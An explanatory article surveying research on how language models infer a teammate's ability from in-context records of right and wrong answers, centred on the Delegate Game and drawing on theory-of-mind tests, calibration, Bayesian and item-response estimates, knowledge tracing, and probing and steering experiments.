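# How language models judge a teammate's ability from examples in context, and how this differs from judging their own

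## What it means to model another agent's ability

A large language model is a program that continues text piece by piece. Developers now often set these models to work with people, other software or other models, and working well with a partner takes some idea of what the partner is good at. Research on whether language models form such an idea and act on it grew out of older work on how children, animals and machines understand other agents. Most of the direct experiments date from 2025 and 2026.

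A model might receive a list of 50 quiz questions, each marked to show whether its teammate got it right. Suppose the teammate got 20 right, or 40%. The model must then either answer a new question or hand it to the teammate, and the team scores a point for a right answer from either one. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) uses this choice as the basis for a test called the Delegate Game.

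If the teammate's 40% accuracy also holds for the new question, the model should answer when its own chance of being right is above 40% and delegate otherwise. It therefore has to estimate both the teammate's chance and its own. Suppose the model would get 90% of one half of the questions right and 10% of the other half. It would score 50% by answering everything itself, which beats the teammate, so a model that compared only overall scores would never delegate. Delegating the harder half would raise the team's score to 65%. But a model that can't tell which questions are hard for it can't gain those 15 points, however carefully it has read the teammate's record.

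*Other-modelling* is forming and using an estimate of what another agent can do, knows or intends. *Self-modelling* is doing the same for oneself, and includes estimating what one would answer. Both fall under *theory of mind*, which is representing oneself and others as agents whose knowledge, beliefs and intentions guide what they do. The term goes back to a 1978 article by Premack and Woodruff on chimpanzees. *ToMBench* (2024), a set of theory-of-mind tests for language models, still uses it broadly to cover attributing mental states to oneself as well as to others.

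Modeling another agent can mean inferring its skill, its knowledge or belief at a given moment, or its intentions, and any of these can easily change without the others. A good chemist who left the room before someone swapped the flasks is still skilled, but she now has a false belief about which flask is which. A rival chemist may have both the skill and the true belief but lie about them. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) tests knowledge, belief and intention separately in a text game about characters who enter and leave a room. A track record of right and wrong answers is mainly evidence of skill, and even then interpreting it requires an assumption about intentions, since a saboteur who answers wrong on purpose can get the same 20 out of 50 as an honest but mediocre teammate.

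Skill is also the least mental of these, because one can estimate it by counting successes and failures, as with a weather forecaster, without representing a mind at all. So when a model follows a teammate's record, this shows other-modelling only in a modest sense.

### The false-belief test

The classic test of theory of mind is about belief. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. The child is asked where Sally will look when she comes back. The right answer is the basket, and to give it the child has to separate what she knows from what Sally knows. In another version, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate", and the question is what someone who has only read the label will expect to find. Language models came to do well on such stories. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) cites a study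 by Kosinski in which OpenAI's GPT-4 solved 75% of them, about the level of six-year-olds.

There are good reasons not to take this at face value. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) points out that GPT-4's training data probably contained the test items. Books also contain many examples of people acting on mistaken beliefs, and a model could learn rules of thumb from these examples without tracking what anyone believes.

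Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, found evidence for this worry by making small changes to the stories and testing GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model. In the original popcorn story, the model correctly gave 99% probability to Sam believing that the bag held chocolate. Ullman then wrote versions in which Sam had no reason to believe this, but the model still gave "chocolate" a high probability: 95% when the bag was transparent, 98% when Sam could not read, and 87% when Sam had filled the bag with popcorn and written the label herself. Not every wording failed. When the prompt asked what Sam loves eating, the model leaned towards popcorn in the transparent case. Ullman compares the model to a machine that gets the times tables right but fails on 213 × 261. Averaging those results would wrongly suggest that the machine has nearly mastered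 multiplication. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), a study of 41 models with publicly available weights, summarizes the earlier literature similarly: models respond to what characters believe, but less reliably than people do, and minor changes break the effect.

The failures are harder to interpret. *Understanding Large Language Models* reports that many of the errors on Ullman's stories disappear when the text spells out what the facts of the scene imply. A model that errs on a story involving transparent plastic may therefore have failed to infer that people can see through it, rather than failed to reason about what they believe. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote new altered stories that models could not have seen in training. They found that reasoning models, a newer kind of system that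 writes out intermediate steps before answering, cope better with such changes. They attribute the gain to greater robustness in finding the right solution, and doubt that the models have acquired a new kind of social reasoning.

Part of the dispute is about what "having" a theory of mind means. Hu and colleagues distinguish matching people's answers from matching the computation people use to reach them. An engineer could program a robot to touch its forehead whenever its camera registers a red dot, and the robot would pass the mirror test for self-recognition without recognising anything. Most of the evidence that language models have a theory of mind concerns their answers, whereas the altered stories are meant to test the computation, so both sides can be right about the question they are asking.

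### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

For a decision like the one about the quiz question, the gap between predicting another agent and adapting to it matters more. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that most tests of theory of mind in language models measure only whether a model can predict another agent, which they call *literal* theory of mind. *Functional* theory of mind is their term for adapting one's own behaviour to the other agent in a rational way. We assume that the two go together in people. For example, we expect someone who is sure that you will play rock to play paper. Riemer's team found language models that could predict another agent but did not adapt to it.

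Their simplest experiment was 100 rounds of Rock, Paper, Scissors against a partner that always makes the same move. A win earns 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. They scored prediction as the share of the partner's moves that the model forecast correctly when prompted. They scored adaptation by regret, the sum over all rounds of r\*ₜ − rₜ, where r\*ₜ is what the best possible play earns in round t and rₜ is what the model earned. Against a partner who always plays rock, the best play earns 1 every round and random play averages 0, a regret of about 1 per round. They also calculated the regret the model would have had if it had always played the best reply to its own forecasts.

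| Player | Moves predicted correctly | Regret per round if it had followed its forecasts | Actual regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program that counts past moves | 97.4% | 0.039 | 0.083 |
| LLaMA-2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.119 | 0.857 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.050 | 0.542 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled 32B | 63.7% | 0.544 | 0.074 |

LLaMA-2 correctly predicted more than nine in ten of its opponent's moves in rock-paper-scissors but played little better than chance. That is hard to justify against an opponent that has played rock eighty times in a row, even though mixing the three moves evenly is the game's Nash equilibrium, the strategy that no opponent can exploit. Forecasting was also not the only obstacle. The later LLaMA-3 70B still had a regret of 0.238 per round when its prompt included its partner's actual next move. A different prompt, with three worked examples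 of good reasoning, reduced the regret to 0.121 without revealing that move, so part of the gap between predicting and playing well comes from the prompt.

The reasoning model in the bottom row, by contrast, played almost perfectly but forecast badly, so neither ability guarantees the other. It also played worse in the same game against a partner whose moves responded to its own, with its regret rising to 0.906.

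These are open models from 2023 to early 2025, and the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) has since called the gap the "knowing-doing gap". In a more recent study, by contrast, GPT-5.4 could use a good description of its opponent but had difficulty working one out from the history of play. Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, had models play a two-choice game of hide-and-seek against programs, some of which learn from the model's moves. The programs follow known rules, so the models' estimates could be compared with the programs' true probabilities and beliefs. When the prompt told GPT-5.4 what the opponent currently believed, its agreement with the best available choice across 54 decisions rose from 66.7% to 96.3%. Having the model write down its own guess at those beliefs did not reliably improve its forecasts. This is compatible with the earlier result,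 because a partner that always plays rock is easy to work out.

Adapting to a partner can also backfire. Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) show in *Smart Alone, Blind Together* that the accuracy a model needs before it should act on its view of a teammate depends on how much harm a wrong action would do, so no single accuracy score can guarantee that acting will help.

### Learning about an agent from a few episodes

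Work on predicting an unfamiliar agent's behaviour from its history predates today's language models. *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) trained a neural network, the ToMnet, to predict the next moves of small artificial agents in a grid. For each new agent, the network received a few past episodes and then a new grid. One part, the character net, turned each past episode into a list of numbers and added the lists together into a summary of what the agent was like. A separate mental state net summarised the agent's moves so far in the current episode. A prediction net combined the two summaries into probabilities for the next move. The two summaries parallel the distinction between an agent's skill, which lasts across episodes, and what it knows at the moment.

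In the simplest experiment each agent had fixed odds of going up, down, left or right or staying put, and the network saw single moves from up to ten past episodes. How much one move ought to count depends on the population that the agent comes from. Rabinowitz's team drew each agent's odds from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of generating random sets of probabilities, whose parameter α controls how even the odds tend to be. If an agent has made a certain move n times out of N, the best estimate of the chance that it makes that move next is

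(n + α) / (N + 5α).

With α = 0.01, nearly every agent has one favourite move, so seeing an agent step left once raises the estimated probability that it will step left again from 20% to 96%. With α = 3, the agents are erratic, and the same observation raises the estimate only to 25%. The trained network came close to these optimal estimates without being given the formula. Similarly, one right answer from a quiz partner is strong evidence of ability if teammates tend to be either very good or very bad, but weak evidence if most are average.

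Later experiments used agents that could see only part of the grid. In a version of the Sally-Anne test, objects sometimes swapped places out of an agent's view, and the ToMnet learned to predict behaviour based on the resulting false belief. However, it was trained only for this kind of prediction, and its predictions were better for agents from its training population than for agents from a different one.

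A general-purpose language model has to rely on *in-context learning* to model a particular teammate. Its weights, the numbers set during training, stay fixed, so it learns about the teammate from the examples in its context, the text it receives with the request. Changing those examples may change its next prediction, and removing them removes the information. The ToMnet worked in much the same way after training. Its weights stored what agents in general tend to do, while its summary of past episodes stored what was specific to the current agent.

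### Confidence, calibration and answer entropy

The other estimate in the quiz case is the model's own chance of being right, and for many models researchers can examine the probabilities behind an answer. Before writing each *token*, which may be a word, part of a word or a single letter, a language model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Suppose that on one four-option question the probabilities for A, B, C and D are 85%, 5%, 5% and 5%, and on another they are 34%, 28%, 22% and 16%. A model that picks the most likely option writes A both times, so a reader who sees only the letter can't tell the two cases apart.

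*Answer entropy* measures the difference as a single number, H = −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the options. It is 0 bits when one option has all the probability and 2 bits when all four are equally likely. The confident answer above has an entropy of about 0.85 bits and the hesitant one about 1.95.

Confidence is useful only to the extent that it predicts correctness. A model is *calibrated* if about 70% of the answers it assigns a 70% probability are correct, and likewise at other levels. If the model in the quiz case is calibrated, it should answer the question where its confidence is 85% and hand the one where its confidence is 34% to its teammate, who has a 40% chance of being right.

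A calibrated model can delegate well only if it also tends to assign higher probabilities to its right answers than to its wrong ones. A model that is right half the time and assigns 50% to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its probabilities give it no basis for choosing which questions to delegate. Among the 2024 and 2025 models that Ackerman tested in the Delegate Game study, the separation between right and wrong answers was moderate at best. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, the right one had the higher probability between 50% and 75% of the time, where 50% is chance.

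Researchers can measure these probabilities, but the model cannot look them up while it computes its answer, because the network's last layer produces them at the end of the computation. Ackerman uses them as a stand-in for an earlier internal signal of confidence that the model might be able to use. The stand-in can be poor, because a model that assigns high probability to a wrong answer also has low entropy.

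## Estimating a teammate's skill from a record of right and wrong answers

In the Delegate Game, Ackerman first gave each model all the questions to answer without a teammate and recorded which ones it got right. The results of this *baseline test* later show whether a model would have correctly answered a question it hands over. Ackerman also recorded token probabilities for models whose developers make them available. For short-answer questions, Ackerman ran the models at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most probable next token, to keep answers as consistent as possible between runs.

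In the first of the game's two phases, the model receives 50 questions from the same set. Each comes with the model's own answer from the baseline test, not marked right or wrong, and a line stating whether the teammate got it right. The teammate's answer does not appear. Nobody played this phase; Ackerman wrote it into the prompt. Ackerman's slides for the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference describe the teammate as "simulated", so all the evidence about its skill is in those 50 marks. When a reader of *How Self-Aware Are LLMs?*, an interim report on the game, asked about the length of the record, the author replied that it had to hold enough data for a decent estimate of ability but still fit in the models' contexts.

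In the second phase, the model gets new questions. If a question is multiple-choice, the model can answer A, B, C or D, or reply T to pass the question to the teammate.

Some early runs also showed the model which of its own 50 answers were right. In those runs, the models repeatedly cited past performance when they explained their decisions. With this record, a model can estimate its own ability the same way it estimates its teammate's, by counting right answers. Without it, the model needs another source of information about itself.

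### The questions and the models

Ackerman's game used 447 questions from GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. It also used a random 500 from SimpleQA, a set of factual questions with short answers, such as a name or a date. In the interim report, models had chosen well which GPQA questions to keep, but had mostly failed to do so on SimpleQA. That difference was hard to interpret because the two sets cover different subjects and only GPQA includes the right answer among a list of choices.

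*Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, a second interim report, therefore introduced a converted version of each set. GPSA is GPQA without the answer options, and SimpleMC is SimpleQA with options added. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 wrote the plausible wrong options. Working alone, the models averaged 48% on the multiple-choice sets and 23% on the short-answer sets. No model exceeded 75% on multiple choice or 42% on short answer, so even a mediocre teammate could often help.

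The final study covered 17 models released between February 2024 and August 2025 by developers including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. The newest, GPT-5 in non-thinking mode and Claude Opus 4.1, have since had successors, so the results describe an earlier generation.

### Whether models delegate more to better teammates

The test for other-modelling varies how many of the teammate's answers are marked right. A model that has estimated the teammate's skill should delegate more often when the record shows more right answers. For the interim report, nine models played on GPQA with teammates of different accuracy, and *How Self-Aware Are LLMs?* reports that all nine passed. It also uses logistic regressions to predict each decision to answer or delegate from several factors at once. The coefficients on the teammate's skill were highly significant, so the link is unlikely to be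 due to chance. However, with enough questions, even a model that delegated only slightly more often to an excellent teammate than to a terrible one would produce a significant coefficient, so significance doesn't show how large the effect is.

Ackerman found that "virtually all" of the models in the larger set delegated more when the teammate's accuracy went up. The strength of this response did not correlate with the models' size or their performance on the questions.

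This test checks only whether delegation changes in the right direction with the teammate's skill, so a model can pass it and still make very poor decisions. When xAI's Grok 3 included an explanation in its reply, it sometimes noted that its teammate had got only 5 of 50 questions right and then delegated anyway. In one case it also gave the answer it would have chosen, to which it had assigned a probability of 74% in the baseline test, and said it was delegating to find out whether the teammate had specific knowledge in this area. Other models rarely delegated even to a teammate with a perfect record. *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs* found the same tendencies to answer or pass too often when it replaced the teammate with an option to skip the question, so a poor estimate of the teammate probably doesn't cause them.

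How much a model changes its delegation between teammates is also a poor measure of how well it has estimated their skill, because the best change depends on how the model's own chance of being right varies across questions. If that chance is spread evenly between 25% and 100%, the model should delegate 20% of the questions to a teammate with 40% accuracy and 60% to a teammate with 70% accuracy. A model with a 90% chance on half of the questions and a 10% chance on the rest should delegate half of them whichever teammate it has. This second model would show no sensitivity between 40% and 70%, even if it had estimated both teammates' accuracy perfectly. So it isn't very surprising that sensitivity didn't track model size or performance. If nearly every model can estimate a teammate's accuracy from the record, the remaining differences may come mainly from how confident the models are and how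 readily they delegate.

Choosing among several partners avoids some of these complications. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) measured how often models picked the most reliable of four peers from a history of interactions. On GPQA, newer models such as DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash did so more than 85% of the time. Two small Qwen models did so 40% to 52.5% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. So size seems to matter for this task, at least at the lower end.

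### What an ideal observer would infer

How good an estimate could a model get from 50 marks? Let p be the teammate's chance of getting a question right, and suppose that p is the same for every question. An observer who knows nothing about the teammate might start by treating every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. After k right answers out of N, the probability of each value of p is proportional to

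pᵏ(1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ,

and the average of p under this distribution is

(k + 1) / (N + 2).

This is the two-outcome version of the formula for agents in a grid, with α = 1. In effect, the observer adds one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to the record. For a teammate with 20 right out of 50, the estimate is 21/52, or about 0.40. There is a 95% probability that p lies between roughly 0.28 and 0.54.

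That interval is wide. A record of 20 out of 50 is 58 times as likely to come from a teammate with a true accuracy of 40% as from one with 60%, but less than 3 times as likely as from one with 50%. But a question is worth one point or none, so the expected gain from delegating it is the average of p. For a single decision, the 40% threshold for answering therefore holds however uncertain the observer is about the teammate.

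The starting assumption matters little after 50 questions. An observer who expects most teammates to be mediocre, as if it had already seen ten right and ten wrong answers, would estimate the teammate's chance of being right at 30/70, or 0.43. A slight miscount doesn't matter much either. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes explained its decisions, and in the examples Ackerman gives, it counted 18 or 19 right answers for a teammate that had 20. A count of 18 lowers the estimate from 0.40 to 0.37. This changes the best decision only on questions where the model's own chance of being right falls between those two numbers, and it lowers the expected score on those questions by at most 0.04 points each.

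An approximate count of a teammate's right answers is nearly as good as an exact one for estimating their skill, provided they are equally likely to get every question right.

### Skill and difficulty

Real teammates do better on easy questions. Exam designers have a standard way to represent this, called item response theory. In its simplest form,

P(correct) = sigmoid(skill − difficulty),

where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. When skill equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. When skill is higher by 1, it is 73%, and when it is lower by 1, it is 27%.

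This changes what the record implies about the next question. Suppose a model has a skill of 0.4, its teammate has a skill of −0.4, and the game has equal numbers of easy, average and hard questions, with difficulties of −1.5, 0 and 1.5.

| Question | Model's chance | Teammate's chance | Best choice | Choice of an observer who only counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 87% | 75% | Answer | Answer |
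| Average | 60% | 40% | Answer | Answer |
| Hard | 25% | 13% | Answer | Delegate |

The teammate gets about 43% of questions right overall. An observer who knows only this figure will compare it with the model's 25% on hard questions and delegate them. This halves the team's chance of getting them right, because the teammate's accuracy on hard questions is far below its average. When difficulty is the same for both partners and skill is a single number, the more skilled partner has the better chance on every question, so the best policy is to answer everything or delegate everything. Splitting the work helps only if the partners find different questions hard.

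Whether this affects the Delegate Game depends on how the simulated teammate's errors were distributed over the 50 questions, which the paper does not specify. If the errors were random, the same 40% applied to hard and easy questions alike, and no model could do better than count the right and wrong answers. If the errors fell mostly on hard questions, the record contained useful information beyond the total.

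A reader of the interim report asked whether the models might just be delegating the hard questions, without any clear idea of themselves or the teammate. That could explain which questions a model delegates, but not why the same model delegates more to a better teammate. In reply, the author pointed out that a teammate's bad record also suggests that the questions are hard, yet all the models delegated less when the record was bad. A model that treated the record only as a sign of difficulty, and delegated whatever looked hard, would have delegated more.

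One teammate's marks are not enough to separate skill from difficulty, because 20 right out of 50 could come from a weak teammate on ordinary questions or a strong one on very hard questions. A language model can partly solve this by reading the questions and judging how hard they look. Another option is to calculate skill and difficulty beforehand and put the numbers in the prompt. *HISE-KT* (2025), a system for predicting students' answers, does this with a version of item response theory in which each question also has a discrimination parameter, which measures how sharply the question separates strong students from weak ones. The language model then predicts whether the student will get the next question right. This may well work better, but we learn less about whether the model could have estimated the student's ability from the record.

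### Skill by topic

A teammate may be good at one subject and bad at another. The natural extension is to replace the single skill with one for each topic:

P(correct) = sigmoid(skill in the question's topic − difficulty).

Suppose the 50 questions include 25 in biology and 25 in physics, and the teammate got 15 of the biology questions and 5 of the physics questions right. The total is still 20. Leaving difficulty aside, the ideal observer now estimates the teammate's chance of being right as 16/27, or 0.59, in biology and 6/27, or 0.22, in physics. If the model has a 45% chance of getting a new question right, it should delegate the question if it is about biology and answer it if it is about physics. An observer who knows only the total would answer it in either case.

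Dividing the record by topic leaves each estimate with half the data, which makes it less certain. The 95% interval for biology runs from about 0.41 to 0.77, and for physics from about 0.09 to 0.39. With ten topics and five questions in each, the estimates would be close to useless on their own. A sensible observer would then assume that skills in different topics are related and move each topic's estimate towards the overall average.

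Nor does one have to decide on the topics in advance. *BaRe-Mem* (2026) describes a method by which a language model can decide when to consult other models, and it estimates the reliability of each adviser from past interactions whose outcomes are known. The part of the score that reflects the source is

wₖ · ψ(q),

where ψ(q) is a list of numbers describing question q, taken from the language model's internal processing, and wₖ is a list of weights for adviser k. If ψ(q) merely indicated the topic, then the weights would amount to one skill per topic. With a richer description, the estimate can vary with any feature of the question that the description captures. However, a separate estimator learns these weights. The method shows how one could represent topic-specific skill, and leaves open whether a language model infers it when it simply reads a record.

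Other systems give the model a ready-made description of its teammates' skills, so it doesn't have to infer them. In one condition of *DecisionBench* (2026), a test of delegation on long tasks, the prompt lists ten other models, with each one's three best skills, two worst skills, and success rates. The instructions recommend delegating when a peer is much better at the skill the current step requires.

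### Whether passing takes more than counting

The most obvious objection to the Delegate Game as a test of other-modelling is that a short program could pass it. The program would estimate the teammate's skill by counting how often "correct" appears next to the teammate's name, and choose T more often when the count is higher.

Opus 4.1's explanations fit this description. In them, the model compares the teammate's total with a total for itself, which it had to make up because it never saw marks for its own answers. In one case it reasoned that it should answer because the teammate's 36% was below 50%. This is a bad rule, since a teammate with a 36% chance of being right is still the better choice when the model's own chance is 20%. None of the published examples mentions the kinds of questions that the teammate got right. But we should be careful with these explanations, because they often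 contradicted one another or the decision they were supposed to justify. Ackerman takes this as a sign that no real internal signal was guiding the model.

Arguably, the models did more than count. Nobody asked them for the teammate's score, so they had to identify the marks as relevant and use them in an unfamiliar decision, where the letter T had a meaning given only in the prompt. Models can fail at this step. In the rock-paper-scissors results, LLaMA-2 forecast its opponent's moves well but barely used the forecasts. Teams of language models have a similar problem. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) reports that when one member has all the knowledge relevant to a task, telling the team who the expert is improves its results only modestly, whereas human teams match their expert once they know who it is. Almost every model's delegation moved in the right direction, which is therefore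 some evidence that the models can act on a teammate's record as well as count it.

I doubt this is enough.

The reply shows that the estimate influences the decision, but not that the estimate is about an agent. A person choosing between two thermometers would also check which one had been right more often. It would help to test a model with two teammates who have the same total score but opposite strengths. One gets 15 of 25 biology questions and 5 of 25 physics questions right, the other has the reverse record, and the model decides which new questions to delegate, with the same new questions for each teammate. If it has inferred where each teammate is strong, it will delegate more biology to the first and more physics to the second, whereas if it uses only the total, it will treat them alike. Neither the model's own strengths nor a general reluctance to delegate could produce the first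 pattern, because the same model is deciding on the same questions in both cases. No one seems to have published this experiment with language models.

Even a positive result would not entirely answer the objection, because a model could keep two counts as easily as one. The dispute is partly about how much structure an estimate needs before it can be called a model of someone. For example, if a teammate fails whenever a problem requires converting units, its errors will appear in both physics and chemistry, and counting by subject will miss the reason. An observer who knew the cause could predict failure on a new kind of question that also involves converting units. Finding such causes from right and wrong marks alone is hard. The teammate's answers would be the best clue, but the Delegate Game hides them.

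### Inferring what a student knows

Research on education comes closer to this kind of inference. *Knowledge tracing* is the task of predicting whether a student will answer the next question correctly, given the student's earlier answers, and researchers have begun to give it to language models. The records are often much more detailed than a list of 50 marks. In *FoundationalASSIST* (2026), each entry contains the question, the student's response, the correct answer, the school skills involved and the number of hints used. A model has to predict either whether the student will be right or what the student will answer. The second task is especially informative because it requires more than a count of right and wrong answers. You can predict from a count that a student will probably get 2 + 3 × 4 wrong, but to predict that the student will write 20, you need to have noticed that this student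 works from left to right.

*ConceptKT* (2026) has a language model make this inference explicitly. The model receives a student's past questions, worked solutions and marks as examples in its context. It identifies the concepts that a new question requires, assesses from the record how well the student has mastered them, and then predicts whether the student will succeed and which missing concepts might cause a failure. This is close to the topic-specific estimate above, with concepts instead of subjects. Unlike the Delegate Game, *ConceptKT* tells the model to analyse the student, so it doesn't show that a model would do this unprompted when deciding whether to hand over a question.

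Students also learn, so a mistake from last month should count for less than one from yesterday. The ideal observer's formula ignores the order of the answers, which is fine for a simulated teammate with fixed skill but not for a child who is still learning fractions.

Specialised knowledge-tracing models currently do this task better than language models. *Faster, Cheaper, More Accurate* (2026) found that they were better at predicting whether a student's next answer would be right. The comparison left out each student's first ten questions, when there is little evidence of skill. Even after 4 right answers out of 10, the ideal observer's 95% interval runs from 0.17 to 0.69. The specialised models may do better because they are trained on many students' records, from which they can learn which mistakes tend to occur together and how quickly people usually improve. A language model that reads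 one student's record must rely on what it learned about students in general from its training text.

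## How a language model could represent another agent's skill internally

Language models learn from text by people of very different ability. The model predicts each token of a document from the tokens before it, and training slightly adjusts its weights to make the actual token more likely next time. Strong and weak writers often continue a text differently, so the model can predict the rest of a document better if it estimates the writer's skill from the opening.

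Suppose half of all programs come from careful programmers and half from careless ones. When their code opens a file, careful programmers add a check for a missing file 90% of the time and careless ones 30%. A model that can't tell them apart should give the check a probability of 60%. But suppose the program has already opened one file and included the check. That is three times as likely from a careful programmer, so the chance that the author is careful rises from 50% to 75%, and the best prediction for the next check is

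0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 30% = 75%.

If the author had left out the first check, the best prediction for the second would be 37.5%. Training scores each prediction by −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to what came next. On this one choice, the average error is 0.97 bits with no information about the author and 0.68 bits when the kind of programmer is known. Information about skill reduces error similarly wherever skill affects what people write.

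Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that a model predicting the next word can infer properties of the agent who probably produced the text so far, and that these inferences can influence what the model writes. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) restates this argument in terms of compression. The training data as a whole is full of contradictions, but a single document tends to reflect one author's perspective, so the most efficient way to encode the document may be to encode the author's beliefs and intentions. The same reasoning could also apply to the author's skill.

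However, the argument doesn't show what form the estimate takes. A model could get much of the benefit from narrow rules, such as "one missing check makes another more likely", without representing general skill. A general estimate is more useful when the evidence is of a different kind from the thing being predicted, for example when confusing variable names suggest that a check will be missing.

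The argument also applies most directly to models trained only to predict text. Developers train assistants further on people's ratings of their answers, which rewards good answers rather than accurate predictions of bad ones. *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) found that models with this further training put nearly all their probability on a single next token, more than models without it do. The teammate in the Delegate Game also wrote none of the prompt, so a model judging it has to apply what it has learned about ability to an agent it only reads about.

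### Reading a chess player's rating from the moves

Chess is convenient for testing the argument because players have numerical ratings, called Elo ratings. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two small language models, with 8 and 16 layers, on the moves of 16 million games from the website Lichess. The models were trained only to predict the next character of a game's written record. Karvonen did not give them the rules of chess or the players' ratings.

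Each layer of such a network turns the text so far into a list of numbers called *activations*. These models had 512 per layer. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers fit the weights on examples where they know the right answer, then test the probe on new examples.

Karvonen's first probe estimated White's rating between turns 25 and 35 with an average error of 150 points, compared with 215 for a probe on an untrained network with random weights. Most of the ratings fell between 1550 and 1900, so even a guess near the middle was rarely far off. Karvonen then had the probe separate players below 1550 from players above 2050. It was right 90.5% of the time on the 16-layer model and 69.3% of the time on an untrained network of the same size. Because the untrained network still retains some information about the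 moves that a probe can use, the evidence that the model learned to estimate skill is the difference of 21 percentage points.

To find out whether the model used this estimate, Karvonen changed it. Subtracting the average activations in 2,000 games by weak players from those in 2,000 games by strong players gave a "skill vector" v. Karvonen then replaced the activations x with

x + αv

while the model played, where α sets the size and sign of the change. Researchers call this *steering*. The opponent was Stockfish, a chess program, at its weakest level. In half of the tests, the game began with 20 random moves.

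| Model and start of game | Win rate, unchanged | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 8 layers, normal | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 16 layers, random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

Almost any damage to a network makes it play worse, so the losses alone would prove little. Damage is a much less likely explanation for the gains after random moves. Karvonen suggests that random moves look like the work of very weak players, so the model predicts more weak moves even though it can play better. In support of this, the probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 games with random openings as low-skill. Adding the skill vector then partly reverses the model's low estimate of the player's skill.

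However, the model is itself producing that player's moves. The experiment shows that a model can infer someone's skill from their behaviour and use that estimate to imitate them, but the chess models never had to use it to decide how much to rely on a partner.

### What a character believes and what is true

A character in a story is more like a teammate, because the model reads about her without having to write as her. In one story from *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024), a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk. A coworker replaces it with almond milk, and Noor either sees this or doesn't. Zhu's team gave the story to Mistral-7B, a small open model, followed by a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk." They trained probes on the model's *attention heads*, the parts of the network that move information between positions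 in the text. One set of probes was trained to detect whether the statement was true, and another whether Noor believed it.

"Self" in the paper's title refers to the view of a reader who knows everything in the story, not to the model's estimate of its own ability.

Probes could read the truth of the statement from many heads. Probes for Noor's belief did no better than guessing on most heads, but exceeded 80% accuracy on a group in the middle layers. Zhu and colleagues then steered the most informative heads while the model answered questions about what the characters believed. On false-belief stories, Mistral was right 33% of the time without steering. Pushing its activations in the direction that the probe associated with the character's belief gave 30% accuracy, about the same as pushing them in a random direction. Zhu and colleagues had also trained a probe to distinguish the four combinations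 of whether the statement was true and whether the character believed it. Pushing activations in this probe's direction for a false statement that the character believed raised accuracy to 66%.

With this push, the share of scenarios in which Mistral answered both the true-belief and false-belief versions correctly rose from 31% to 58%. A preference for the false-belief answer in every story can't easily explain that rise, though Mistral's accuracy on stories where the character's belief was true did fall, from 95% to 85%. The results for a second model, DeepSeek-7B, are less convincing. Its accuracy rose from 47% to 74% on false beliefs and fell from 73% to 63% on true ones, while the share with both versions correct barely moved, from 37% to 38%.

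The direction that Zhu's team found with questions about belief also raised Mistral's accuracy at predicting what a character with a false belief would do, from 30% to 40%. The models the team tested are small and from an earlier generation. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes evidence that belief representations improve with model size, but that representations of other people's beliefs remain sensitive to irrelevant changes in the prompt.

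### Why a readable signal may not drive a decision

In Mistral, a probe could read the character's belief, but pushing the activations in the probe's direction hardly changed the answers. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a stronger signal about what was actually true may have overpowered the push. Any probe may pick up information that has little effect on the model's output. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026), which probes for how mentally demanding a question is, notes that a model may organise its activations by this property without using it to generate text.

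One clear example is Maia-2, a chess network that takes a player's rating as an input and predicts the move a person with that rating would make. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at its lowest rating setting but finds the best move at higher ones. They trained probes for 172 facts about a position, such as whether a piece is under threat. The probes were about 96% accurate on average, and their accuracy hardly changed with the rating setting. So at a low setting, Maia-2 still represents threats but often chooses moves that don't address them.

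The information was also enough to choose better moves. When Jiao's team retrained only the network's last layer, with a separate version for each kind of fact, the share of best moves in the lowest rating band rose from 14.4% to 82.8% on positions held back from training. Similarly, a probe might recover a teammate's score perfectly from a model that almost never delegates.

Geometry is another reason why the best direction for reading skill may not be the best for steering the model's answers. Suppose one activation, a, equals skill plus the length of the text, and another, b, equals the length alone. The best probe computes a − b, which gives skill exactly. But if the later layers use only a to choose an answer, part of a push along the probe's direction goes into changing b, which doesn't affect the answer. A push of length 1 in that direction changes a by only about 0.71. A push of the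 same length along the difference between the average activations for high and low skill, with text length the same on average, changes a by the full 1.

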